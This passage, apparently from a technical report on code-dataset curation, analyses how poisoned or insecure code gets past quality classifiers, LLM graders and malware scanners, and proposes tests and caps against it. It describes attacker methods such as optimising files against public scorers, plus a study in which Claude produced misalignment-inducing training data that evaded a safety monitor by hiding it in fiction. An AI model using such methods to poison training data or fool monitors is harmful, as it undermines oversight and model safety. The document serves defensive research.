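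At least three pipelines grade code with the same prompt. ByteDance published it in the *Seed-Coder* report, and the Swallow Project and then *UltraData-Code* adopted it. ByteDance Seed wrote in *Seed-Coder Open-Sourced* that the company shared its recipe for curating data to help progress in the field.

Sharing a good prompt saves work and makes datasets easier to compare, but every pipeline that adopts the prompt also has the same gaps, such as the missing question about security. Using a different grading model may not help much, because the three models in ByteDance's comparison agreed closely.

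The shared prompt makes little difference to whether a file gets into a dataset. Seed-Coder removes only about a tenth of its files, and UltraData-Code's quality minimum removes only about 8% in Python, so most tidy files would pass under almost any prompt. The shared prompt matters more where curators use the grades to pick a small top tier, because a file designed to score well for one dataset could then gain extra weight in several.

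Different corpora can also share a classifier. UltraData-Code applies its selection method to The Stack v3 too, with a new relevance threshold for each language. A file that passes in one corpus is therefore likely to pass in the other, although the two teams collected their data separately.

### When anyone can score a file in advance

UltraData-Code's classifiers are public, so anyone can score a file before publishing it. An attacker could score several versions and upload only the highest-scoring one. Files can also be tested against fixed rules in advance, but a public classifier also shows how far a file is above or below the cutoff.

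Keeping a scorer private would give limited protection if its prompt is public. An attacker could give the prompt to another language model and get roughly the same grade, because different models tend to agree. The attacker would not know the exact cutoff, but that matters little if the filter excludes only the lowest-scoring tenth of files.

The benefit of releasing classifiers seems to outweigh this risk, because other researchers can run known harmful files through them and measure the pass rate. A curator who wants some secrecy can publish the main classifier and keep private a second one trained on different questions. Files that score well on the public classifier but badly on the private one would be worth reading, especially if they are about to enter a top tier.

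## Testing whether harmful code passes the quality classifier

A quality classifier may reject some poisoned files, but it also rejects clean ones, so it can either lower or raise the share of poisoned files in the data that remains. The share rises if poisoned files pass at a higher rate than clean ones, and a curator can measure both rates.

### How a filter changes the share of poison

Let p be the share of poisoned files before filtering, b the pass rate for poisoned files and a the pass rate for clean ones. After filtering,

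share of poison = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

When p is small, this is close to p × b/a, so the filter dilutes the poison if b/a is below 1 and concentrates it if b/a is above 1.

If one file in 100,000 in a corpus is poisoned, a filter that drops only the lowest-scoring tenth, as Seed-Coder's does, keeps about 90% of clean files. Even if every poisoned file passes, the poisoned share rises by a factor of only 1.11. A strict filter that keeps 10% of clean files and 95% of poisoned ones raises that share by a factor of 9.5, to 9.5 poisoned files per 100,000.

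Since b can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/a, so a curator can calculate the worst case before testing anything. In *UltraData-Code*, the quality minimum alone keeps about 92% of Python files, which limits the ratio to 1.08. The full selection rule keeps about 13%, which raises the limit to 7.7. The ratio would approach 7.7 only if almost all the poisoned files counted as algorithmic code.

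It is less clear how much a higher share helps the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, and a filter cannot increase that number. If an attacker submits 1,000 poisoned files, 950 pass the strict filter. But with a fixed training budget, the model trains on each of those about ten times instead of once. Repeating a file ten times probably has more effect than training on it once, though it may have less than training on ten different files.

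### Poison that researchers have run through filters

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) urged researchers to test how well different filters reduce poisoning. The closest test on code is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied Poison Fountain, a service whose developer wants to spoil AI training data. Participating website owners redirect crawlers to the service, which answers each request with new text or code that reads normally but often contains errors. Unlike the malware campaigns, the service is aimed at models.

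Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026. Three of the researchers checked 164 code samples by hand and found defects in 109, or 66.5%. More than half of the samples misused a real programming interface, and more than half had broken logic. These are mostly ordinary errors, and the study did not count security flaws separately.

The team then ran 1,003 code samples through a reproduction of StarCoder2's filters, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 unfiltered files from GitHub. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance, because its 95% interval is about −0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, since the GitHub files came from only 104 repositories. Among the hand-checked samples, the share with defects was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after.

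Checking for invented libraries would not have done much to detect the poisoned code. Only 3.0% of its imports failed to resolve, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, where files often import other parts of their own project.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 180 pairs of poisoned and clean files from TrojanPuzzle, a published attack on code-completion models. The poisoned files' pass rate was at most 3.3 percentage points lower than the clean files', a difference of two files in a set of 60.

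StarCoder2 filters code with rules and has no learned quality score, so these results support the earlier inference about rules but don't show how a classifier would treat the same code. The study also had to assume that the code would reach public repositories, which is plausible because at least one tool already packages this kind of code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of this code a GitHub crawl would collect.

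They tested learned classifiers on the service's poisoned text. The classifier from DCLM, an open web dataset, scored 42.6% of that text above its cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. A curator who used this classifier alone would keep poisoned text at 3.8 times the rate of real pages, which would increase the poison's share of the dataset. Most of the poisoned text imitates technical documentation, which may explain the high scores.

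The complete DCLM pipeline, however, kept only 0.1% of the poisoned text. Most of the text the study's pipelines removed failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and genuine technical documentation failed it even more often. The rule kept out poison by accident, and a curator who relaxed it to recover the documentation would lose that protection. Testing both the classifier and the whole pipeline would reveal this.

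Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting comments on web pages. They replaced real comments on archived pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then applied the filters used for the Dolma 3 corpus. Of the pages whose planted text survived extraction, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a learned quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments.

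The filters therefore slightly reduced the proportion of poisoned data, but the classifier scored whole pages, and a short comment can hardly change the score of a long page. An attacker who adds a harmful line to a good source file may likewise hardly change the file's score.

Harmful code that passes the filter won't necessarily have a lasting effect, either. Graf and colleagues trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to prefer that company. After tuning on clean instructions, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million.

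*Winter Soldier* (2025) describes another kind of poison, artificial text that data owners could plant to find out whether a model had trained on their data. A quality classifier from Nvidia rated every piece as low quality, but the text had not been designed to be inconspicuous.

DCLM's classifier also did well against incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues recreated the page format of a crawler trap, a site that feeds crawlers endless generated pages, and filled it with meaningless text. The rule-based filters of FineWeb, another web dataset, kept 91.9% of these pages, while DCLM's pipeline kept none.

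| Filter tested | Poisoned material | Poison kept | Comparison material kept | Ratio b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 rules | Code from Poison Fountain | 93.6% | 95.0% of raw GitHub files | 0.99 |
| DCLM classifier alone | Text from Poison Fountain | 42.6% | 11.2% of English web pages | 3.8 |
| Full DCLM pipeline | Text from Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 0.2% of raw web pages | Too few files to tell |
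| Dolma 3 filters with classifier | Pages with planted comments | 5.5% | 7.2% of pages with natural comments | 0.76 |
| Nvidia classifier | Artificial text in *Winter Soldier* | None | Not reported | 0 |

Learned classifiers thus seem to reject gibberish well but not fluent text that is wrong. None of these studies measured how often harmful code passes a learned code classifier such as Seed-Coder's, so a curator who wants that number will probably have to measure it.

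### What sways a model that grades code

Code scorers learn from grades that larger language models assign, so whatever misleads the grader can also mislead the scorer. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily superficial changes mislead models that judge whether code is correct. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They removed all comments, then changed the code without affecting what it did. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged both versions.

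A comment that simply declared the code correct had a large effect on acceptance rates, as the table shows for Python. The last two columns give the acceptance rate for wrong code divided by the rate for correct code without the comment, to represent a case where only the wrong code has the comment.

| Judge | Wrong code accepted | Wrong code accepted with the comment | Correct code accepted without it | Ratio without comment | Ratio with comment |
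|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Even with the comment, the ratios stay below 1, so these judges would still reduce the share of wrong code. A grader asked about correctness can therefore be useful even when it makes many mistakes, but the grading prompts for quality scorers mostly cover other criteria.

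Claims of expertise mattered less. A comment implying that an expert wrote the code raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong Python code by 2.3 points and lowered Claude's by 0.6. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters had a larger effect, unexpectedly raising acceptance of the wrong Python code by 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 11.7 for Claude. But the same change could lower a quality score, because Seed-Coder's prompt rewards good names.

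Comments that described the wrong task made the judges stricter. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python solutions fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. But these judges had a separate description of the problem, so they could detect the conflict. A quality grader usually gets only the file, so it can check a misleading comment only against the code itself.

Moon and colleagues also asked the judges to write test cases before deciding, but this did not remove the biases. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to them. All six models are now old. Newer graders may do better, but a curator should test that before relying on it.

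The wording around the code can also change a model's verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave models pairs of solutions and added cues to the prompt without changing the code. On a test-writing task, distracting material reduced the accuracy of a GPT-based judge from 77.46% to 62.51%. A curator may paste text that an attacker wrote, such as a file path or project description, into the grading prompt. Leaving that text out is safer.

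Zhao and colleagues also found that one general-purpose Qwen model gave an answer in the required format only about 44% of the time. A pipeline needs a rule for files without a valid grade. If it admits them by default, an attacker could get files accepted by writing them so that the grader fails to return a valid grade.

More specific questions don't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to look for the same four kinds of defect as human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with the human labels at between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.92. The test covered both text and code, so it doesn't give an error rate for code alone, but it suggests that adding a line about correctness to a prompt may achieve less than a curator expects.

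### Poison written to pass inspection

The code in Poison Fountain passed the rules even though no one had tailored individual samples to them. Other researchers have written poison specifically to avoid detection.

Yan, Wang and colleagues presented an early example for code, CodeBreaker, in 2024. They used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that it still worked and kept its flaw but evaded vulnerability detectors. Code-completion models that they fine-tuned on the poisoned files suggested insecure code when a trigger was present. Some earlier attacks had put the harmful text in comments, which a curator could remove without changing the program.

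CodeBreaker was designed to defeat vulnerability detectors, not quality scorers. A tidy vulnerable file may get a good quality score without being rewritten. A pipeline that uses both a vulnerability detector and a quality scorer would be harder to get past than either check alone. Changes that confuse a detector can make code more convoluted, which might lower its quality score, and this possible conflict is worth testing.

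Later work has questioned whether inspecting the data is enough. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack that builds on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that doesn't visibly express it. The paper reports that filtering failed even when the defender knew exactly how the poison had been placed. Having a different model paraphrase every sample did not stop the attack either. The attack worked on several models, including GPT-4.1.

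This result is serious for anyone who relies on content filters, but the conditions it tested are quite different from a public code crawl. The attack works only if a trait survives in otherwise ordinary samples from a dataset the attacker has influenced. A crawled corpus mixes files from millions of unrelated people, and the attacker controls few of them.

An attacker can also use a model to search for data that passes a known check. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses in production. Claude could test its data against that monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded. Most of the successful data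 hid the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

The monitor in this experiment was a safety screen, which checks for concerning content, whereas a quality score measures whether a file is well made and useful for training. A file that openly teaches how to write insecure code could get a high quality score and fail a safety screen, while a harmless but messy script could pass the screen and get a low score. Passing one check is therefore no evidence that a file would pass the other. Balcells Obeso and colleagues got poison past a screen that checked for harm, which is harder than getting it past a scorer trained on style.

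The experiment deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise on the monitor itself and was writing data for fine-tuning, where a small dataset can change a model a great deal. An outsider who publishes code has less control but could run the same kind of search against a public classifier.

### A matched-pair test

A curator can test whether a quality classifier gives lower scores to code with security flaws by scoring pairs of files that differ only in the flaw. Public benchmarks contain suitable material. The Juliet test suite, distributed by the US standards agency NIST, has flawed and corrected versions of small C, C++ and Java programs. PrimeVul includes real C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix. For Python, a curator could collect security fixes from open-source projects.

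Juliet often puts both versions of a pair in one file, with names and comments that reveal which is flawed, so the curator has to separate them and remove the labels. If the scorer normally grades complete files, isolated functions should go back into complete files. Well-known benchmark examples may be in the grading model's own training data, so some pairs should come from recent fixes. The curator then runs both versions through the scorer, using the pipeline's real cutoff.

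Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

| | Vulnerable version passes | Vulnerable version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe version passes** | 880 | 30 |
| **Safe version fails** | 20 | 70 |

The pass rate is 90% for vulnerable files and 91% for safe ones. Only the 50 pairs with different outcomes affect the difference. If v is the number of pairs in which only the vulnerable version passes, s the number in which only the safe version does, and n the total, then

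difference = (v − s) / n

standard error = √(v + s − (v − s)² / n) / n

The difference is −1.0 points with a standard error of 0.7, which gives a 95% interval of −2.4 to +0.4, so the scorer might penalise the flaws slightly or not at all. With 1,000 vulnerable files and 1,000 unrelated safe ones, the interval would have been nearly twice as wide.

Benchmarks often contain many variants of one template, which tend to pass or fail together, so the curator should calculate the interval by resampling whole templates or projects rather than single pairs. Results for each type of flaw are also worth reporting, because a scorer may penalise a hard-coded password, which looks untidy, but not a weak encryption mode.

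A security fix usually makes a function a little longer, which may account for some of the score differences. The curator can measure this effect with control pairs, by making a harmless change of similar size, such as adding a redundant check, and scoring the file before and after. If harmless edits change the score as much as security fixes do, the scorer isn't responding to security.

Matched pairs show whether the scorer detects the flaw, but they don't give the concentration ratio. For that, the curator also needs the pass rate of a random sample of the corpus. The ratio then has two parts:

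b / a = (b / t) × (t / a)

Here t is the pass rate of the safe twins. The first part measures how much the flaw lowers the pass rate, and the second measures how much more often this kind of file passes than the average file. Suppose a strict filter keeps 58% of vulnerable files, 60% of their safe twins and 12% of the corpus. The flaw reduces the pass rate by only a thirtieth, while the style of the files multiplies it by five. As a result, vulnerable files make up 4.8 times as large a share of the filtered data as of the original corpus. A curator who looked only at the pairs would conclude that the filter was almost neutral.

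The first part is the one to improve when the scorer misses flaws. If the second part is large, the files are well written, and the curator can't lower it without losing good code.

Both versions should also go through the whole pipeline, one pair at a time. Otherwise, near-deduplication will usually remove one of the two versions and make the comparison meaningless.

Finally, the curator should keep a second scorer out of the design process. It should use both different questions and a different grading model, since models given the same prompt tend to agree. If a change lowers the pass rate of vulnerable files on the main scorer but not on the second, it may be tuned to the test files rather than to the flaws in them.

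The second scorer can also help find files that someone tuned to the first. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary files and follow a bell curve. Files two standard deviations above average on the first scorer should average about 1.6 above on the second, and about 0.4% of them would score average or below. That is still 4,000 in a million such files, so a gap this large justifies inspecting a file but not deleting it. Several large gaps in projects with the same owner would be more suspicious.

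### What could reduce the pass rate

The most direct improvement is a separate grade for security. If it rejected 60% of vulnerable files and 5% of safe ones, it would pass vulnerable files at 0.42 times the rate of safe ones (0.4 / 0.95), which would reduce the strict filter's ratio from 9.5 to 4.0. The security grade would have to reject about 90% of vulnerable files to cancel the concentration completely. That would be difficult, since language models agreed poorly with people on defects in the Poison Fountain samples.

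A small security scorer should learn from matched pairs as well as ordinary graded files. If the vulnerable training examples mostly come from student projects, the scorer could learn to recognise student projects instead of vulnerabilities, and pairs remove that shortcut. Pairs may also show that the scorer's input is too coarse. The quality scorer in *UltraData-Code* takes only a numerical summary of each file as input, and changing one argument in a function call may hardly affect that summary. In that case, the security scorer would need the code itself as input.

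Removing comments before grading security would prevent false claims of safety in them from influencing the grade. But the grader could then no longer detect disagreements between comments and code, so it may be best to grade a sample both with and without comments and read the files whose grades differ most.

Adding more scorers of the same kind can increase the share of poisoned files in the filtered data. If three scorers each kept 95% of poisoned files and 90% of clean ones, made independent decisions, and a file had to pass all three, 86% of the poisoned files and 73% of the clean ones would remain. The ratio of these two retention rates would rise from 1.06 with one scorer to 1.18 with three. An ensemble helps only if at least one member rejects poisoned files more often than clean ones, so a security grade and a quality score make a better pair than two quality scores.

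A private scorer makes it harder for an attacker to find a version of a file that passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who can test 45 versions offline has a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes. With a private scorer, the attacker has to publish the versions and wait for a dataset release to see whether any were included, and deduplication before scoring would reduce similar versions to one. Like secret rules, a private scorer does little about tidy files that would pass anyway.

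Random retention means choosing some of the training data at random instead of by score. If half the mix comes from the strict selection with a ratio of 9.5 and half from a random sample of the corpus, the overall ratio is (9.5 + 1) / 2, or 5.25. This makes a high score less useful to an attacker even if nobody knows which files are poisoned. However, half the mix is then of average quality, which would lose much of the improvement that strict selection produced in *UltraData-Code*.

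Randomly dropping half of the files that pass the filter halves the expected number of poisoned files but leaves their share of the data unchanged. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned files in the training data then has to get about 500 past the filter, which is only a small obstacle for someone who can generate files easily.

A curator can also have a model rewrite the selected files, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from artificial phrases meant to disrupt a model, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims that one product was better than another. A bad coding habit is probably more like a claim, because it is part of what a model learns from the file. The curator should therefore run the rewritten files through the matched-pair test too, and count how many of the vulnerable originals still have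 the flaw after rewriting.

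## Screening directly for malicious and insecure code

Quality filters catch some malware by accident, but a curator can also search for harmful code directly. Malicious code does harm when somebody runs it, for example by stealing passwords. Insecure code usually works as intended, but a model that trains on it may learn insecure practices, such as encrypting data in ECB mode. Finding the two kinds takes different tools, because a malware scanner wouldn't normally flag ECB, and a tool that checks for weak encryption may miss a program that uploads the user's passwords over a secure connection.

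### Scanning for known malware

A signature scanner compares files with records of known malware. Some signatures are hashes of whole files, which no longer match if anyone edits a single character. Others are distinctive sequences of bytes, which still match after edits elsewhere in the file. Scanning is fast enough for a whole corpus and raises few false alarms, but it mostly finds malware that somebody has already reported.

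According to BigCode's *Datasets*, version 1.2 of The Stack excluded "initially flagged malicious files (not exhaustive)". The StarCoder2 team later scanned its source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. They added signatures from an outside supplier, SaneSecurity, except those with a high risk of false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000. This count includes only files ClamAV recognised, so it doesn't show how much malware the scan missed.

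The Stack v3 seems not to have been scanned for malware. A copy of Hugging Face's card for the training version lists no malware scan among the processing stages and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code. Hugging Face's page for the full version describes the training version as deduplicated, quality-filtered and redacted for personal information, with no mention of malware. Anyone who builds on The Stack v3 should therefore plan to scan it themselves.

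The full version is better to scan. It stores each distinct file once and lists every repository that contains it, so one match is enough to find all the copies. In the training version, Hugging Face replaced the IP addresses and access keys it detected with placeholders, which could remove the server address that a signature matches. Repeating the scan before each training run also helps, because malware uploaded just before a crawl may not have a signature until months later.

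### Looking for malicious behaviour

Static rules look for suspicious behaviour instead of known files. For example, a rule might flag any program that decodes a long string and then executes it. Rules can catch new malware, but they also flag legitimate programs that do similar things, and their quality varies a lot. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Python packages in which the rule-based tool GuardDog had a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 92.9%, while another tool, Application Inspector, had 28.2% and 17.2%.

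A language model can go further and judge what a program is for, but sending it whole repositories is expensive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues designed their own detector, MalTotal, to give the model only the relevant code:

1. **Find sensitive calls.** MalTotal searches for functions that run other programs, use the network, handle files, read private data or encrypt things. Its list has 2,147 functions built into Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and PHP, and a language model assesses functions from outside libraries. Repositories with no sensitive calls go no further.
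2. **Extract the context.** From each call, MalTotal works backwards to collect the code that affects it, including where the data comes from and under what conditions the call runs. It follows chains of up to three function calls and merges extracts that overlap.
3. **Judge the intent.** The language model DeepSeek-V3 reads each extract, decides whether it is malicious and gives a reason.

In one example, a program collects browser cookies in one function and sends them to a fixed web address elsewhere in the file. Either step alone could be innocent, but the extract shows them together.

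On a sample of 2,168 repositories, extraction reduced the text the model had to read by 94% and the cost from $86.25 to $5.19. It also improved accuracy, with recall on Python at 96.9%, compared with 91.2% when the model read whole suspicious files.

| Language | Malicious samples | Harmless samples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 | 3,256 | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 3,438 | 6,107 | 93.3% | 88.9% |
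| Java | 75 | 75 | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 143 | 143 | 98.5% | 90.2% |
| Go | 80 | 80 | 95.9% | 87.5% |

Of the nine tools tested, MalTotal had the highest F1 score in every language, averaging 93.1%. But between a third and a half of the test samples were malicious, a far higher share than in any crawl. Judging from the Python figures, MalTotal flagged about 4% of the harmless packages, which would mean many false alarms in a large corpus.

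The developers also ran it on 7.3 million files from 120,000 GitHub repositories, for $338 in model fees. It flagged 1,553 repositories, which security researchers reviewed by hand. They confirmed 564 as malicious and found 502 to be harmless. The other 487 were openly labeled as security research, penetration testing or malware collections.

Only 36% of the repositories MalTotal flagged were confirmed malware, even though the sample came from StarScout's data on suspicious stars, where malware is probably much more common than on GitHub as a whole. The false-positive rate was about 0.4%. If one repository in 10,000 were malicious, and MalTotal had 90% recall and the same false-positive rate, about 2% of the repositories it flagged would be malicious. Of the confirmed repositories, 200 were in C or C++, for which the developers published no accuracy figures.

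At the same price per repository, screening the 173 million repositories in the training version of The Stack v3 would cost about $490,000 in model fees. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle. MalTotal took about 140 seconds per repository in the smaller sample, so screening the whole dataset would take about nine months with 1,000 repositories processed in parallel. Most curators would do better to run MalTotal only on the subsets that get extra weight in training and on repositories that already look suspicious for other reasons.

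MalTotal can't follow a program from one language into another. In one case it missed malware because the harmful part was in a separate PowerShell script. The developers also warn that misleading comments could sway the model that makes the final judgement.

### Finding insecure code

Vulnerability analysers such as CodeQL look for known kinds of security flaw. For example, they can trace a file name typed by a user through a program to see whether the program opens the file without checking the name. Coding agents can do similar work by searching a project and reasoning about what they find.

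*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 265 known flaws in real C, C++ and Java projects. The table combines the results across languages.

| Tool | Known flaws found | Warnings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 192 of 265 (72%) | 31% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 165 of 265 (62%) | 46% |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 3% |
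| SpotBugs (Java only) | 23 of 155 (15%) | 2% |
| Semgrep | 7 of 215 (3%) | 0.3% |

The last column probably understates precision, because a warning about a real but unrecorded flaw counts as wrong. The researchers therefore also ran the tools on 24 current projects and had the warnings assessed for accuracy. About 79% of Claude Code's 131 warnings were false, compared with 20% of Codex's 44. However, Codex did most of the assessment, including for its own warnings. Human reviewers checked 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94%.

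These tests covered eight kinds of flaw, including memory errors and command injection, but not weak encryption. Simple rules may be enough to catch the ECB example, because the code normally has to name the mode.

Newer models find more flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (October 2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues gave eight models the original code changes that had introduced 265 flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed 23. A flaw counted as found only if the model explained it correctly. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw.

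A filter can drop a file without identifying its exact flaw, so those misses might still help remove insecure code. But a filter that dropped every file with a reported problem would also remove most of the repaired code. When the models reviewed versions in which the flaw had been fixed, they still reported a problem in one of the same files in about three-quarters of the reviews. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the reports were false.

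Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws at about $0.44 per change, while GPT-6 luna found 55.5% at about $0.02. At those prices, reviewing the 12.1 million pull requests that Singhal and colleagues collected would cost about $5.3 million with Claude Opus 5.5 or about $240,000 with GPT-6 luna.

In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test on general software defects, Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. Because a reviewer that makes mostly useful comments can still miss most defects, a curator should test it on files with known flaws before relying on it.

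### Why one insecure file doesn't reveal an attacker

Honest developers also use ECB. The model in Schuster and colleagues' experiment sometimes suggested it even before the attack, presumably because it had learned it from ordinary projects. A detector that reads only the file can't distinguish a poisoned file from an ordinary one containing the same code. If 10,000 ordinary files and 250 poisoned ones use ECB in the same way, only 2.4% of the files the detector flags for ECB will be poisoned, and improving the detector won't change that percentage.

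A file can also look insecure when it isn't. CodeQL reported 6,345 possible null-pointer errors in gpac, a multimedia project. Li, Jiang and colleagues attributed 4,827 of them to a project convention. The functions involved never return null in normal use, so the code that calls them doesn't check for it.

Malicious intent is easier to detect across many files than in one, because the poisoned files must all contain the same insecure pattern. Suppose ECB mode normally appears in 5% of files that use AES, but appears in all 40 such files from a group of new accounts. That is very unlikely to be chance, although the account owners might all have followed the same bad tutorial.

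This is an inference from how the attacks work. The flaws in Yang and colleagues' test were accidents, so the test doesn't show whether a model could recognise a coordinated attempt. It does suggest that models have trouble combining evidence from several files, since those tested found about seven in ten flaws whose cause was in one file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more.

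A curator doesn't have to prove intent before dealing with an insecure file. A model trained on code that uses ECB mode learns the same habit whether the code was planted or written in good faith, so it makes sense to treat the files alike. Evidence of intent matters more when the curator is deciding whether to exclude the rest of an account's work.

### What a flag means when harmful files are rare

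As with detectors of AI-written text, most flagged files will be innocent if harmful ones are rare. Here the formula also has to allow for the detector's own errors. If π is the share of harmful files, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate (the share of clean files it flags), then

P(harmful | flagged) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one file in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a corpus of 100 million files, the results would be:

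| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 999,990 | 98,999,010 | 99,999,000 |

Only about one flagged file in 1,050 is harmful. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that found all 1,000 harmful files would still flag a million clean ones. For half the flagged files to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 clean files.

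Running a second detector on the flagged files helps more. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 900 harmful files and 10,000 clean ones would remain flagged, or one harmful file in 12. But real detectors probably share many mistakes. For example, a set of rules and a language model can both flag a legitimate remote-administration tool as malicious.

### Whether to discard every flagged file

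In pretraining, discarding all the flagged files in this example could be reasonable. It would remove 95% of the harmful files and only 1% of the corpus, whereas the five-star threshold in the SantaCoder experiment removed 69%. Nobody would have to review a million files by hand, and the owners of the discarded clean files would lose nothing on GitHub. The 50 harmful files left would also be well below the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their crude backdoor. But an attacker who rewrote the files to escape detection could get far more through, because the 95% recall would no longer apply.

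The main drawback is that false positives are concentrated in certain kinds of program. The harmless repositories that MalTotal flagged were mostly tools such as remote-administration programs and system monitors. Suppose this kind of software makes up 2% of the corpus, and false positives make up 1%, half of them in this software. Discarding every flagged file would then remove a quarter of the software, and the model might become noticeably worse at system administration. A curator should therefore check how much each category would lose, as well as the total.

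If filtering would remove too much of one category, the curator can run its flagged files through a second detector before discarding any. The curator can also keep doubtful files in the main corpus but leave them out of the smaller sets that get extra weight late in training. Those sets are also small enough to review more closely. A confirmed malware match, however, is a good reason to exclude the whole repository and look at the owner's other projects.

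Discarding files is less suitable for insecure code, because vulnerability analysers flag so much ordinary software. Replacing a file with a corrected version loses much less data. The deduplicated version of The Stack v2 still contains files affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and about 17% of its file versions have newer versions. Where the newer version fixes a known flaw, the curator can use it without relying on a detector.

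### Security research and teaching material

Some repositories contain malicious code for good reasons. A course may include a simple keylogger, a program that records what someone types, to show students how to detect one. Masud (2024), in *Unveiling A Hidden Risk*, collected 35,200 GitHub repositories that described themselves as being for educational purposes only. About 22,200 of them had both a description and a README, and GPT-3.5 rated each of these twice. It rated 9,294 (42%) malicious both times. Keyloggers were the most common type, with 1,071 repositories.

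GPT-3.5 was given only each repository's title, description and README, so its ratings reflect what the projects claimed to be. A manual check of 100 repositories supported 85 of the ratings. Newer models may do better, but no model can tell from a README whether the code matches the description.

An educational label is also weak evidence that a repository is safe, because anyone can add one. MalTotal's developers set aside the 487 repositories that described themselves as security research or similar because they were cautious about accusing anyone of spreading malware. But if a curator automatically admitted such repositories, an attacker could get malware into the dataset by adding one sentence to a README.

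Removing all of this material may also make a model worse at recognising exploits and malware, which matters if developers will use it to review code. None of these studies measured this effect. A curator could measure it by training two small models, one with the material and one without, and comparing how well they find security flaws and how readily they write malware.

For now, it seems sensible to keep material that explains an attack and how to prevent it, and to drop working malware that comes with little explanation. Examples that show flawed code next to a corrected version are especially worth keeping, provided the flawed version stays labeled. If a cleaning step removes the comments, the model trains on the insecure code without the warning.

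## Limiting any one actor's share and auditing the finished corpus

Every filter misses some harmful files, so a curator also needs limits that work when nobody has noticed an attack, such as a cap on how much of the corpus can come from one owner. Hugging Face lists no such cap for The Stack v3. The dataset's crawler took up to a million files from each repository, and the training version thins out repositories above 1.5 gigabytes. These technical limits apply to each repository, and an owner can have any number of repositories.

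### Caps on owners and groups

A cap on each owner's contribution should be a number of files rather than a share of the corpus, because in Souly and colleagues' experiments the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. Even a cap of 0.001% of The Stack v3's 4.9 trillion training tokens would let one owner contribute 49 million tokens, or 49,000 files of 1,000 tokens each.

With a cap of ten files per owner, an attacker would need only 25 accounts to get 250 files into the corpus. The game-cheat campaign had 1,557 accounts on GitHub, which could have contributed 15,570 files under this cap. The curator therefore also has to cap groups of accounts linked by shared traces, such as creation dates and file layouts. Linking accounts by mistake does less harm under a cap than under a rule that excludes the whole group. If a programming class is mistaken for a sybil network, for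 example, the corpus loses only some of its homework.

However, the linking has to be almost complete. Suppose a linked group may contribute 100 files in total and each unlinked account may contribute ten. To keep the game-cheat network below 250 files, the curator would have to link all but 14 of its 1,557 accounts.

Low caps also remove a lot of good code. The average repository in The Stack v3's training version has about 28,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens per file, that is 28 files, and a cap of ten would remove 18 of them. Such a low cap makes more sense for the small subsets that get extra weight late in training. In pull request data, a cap should apply to whoever wrote the text as well as to the repository's owner, because outsiders can comment on popular projects.

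### Signals that need time or other people

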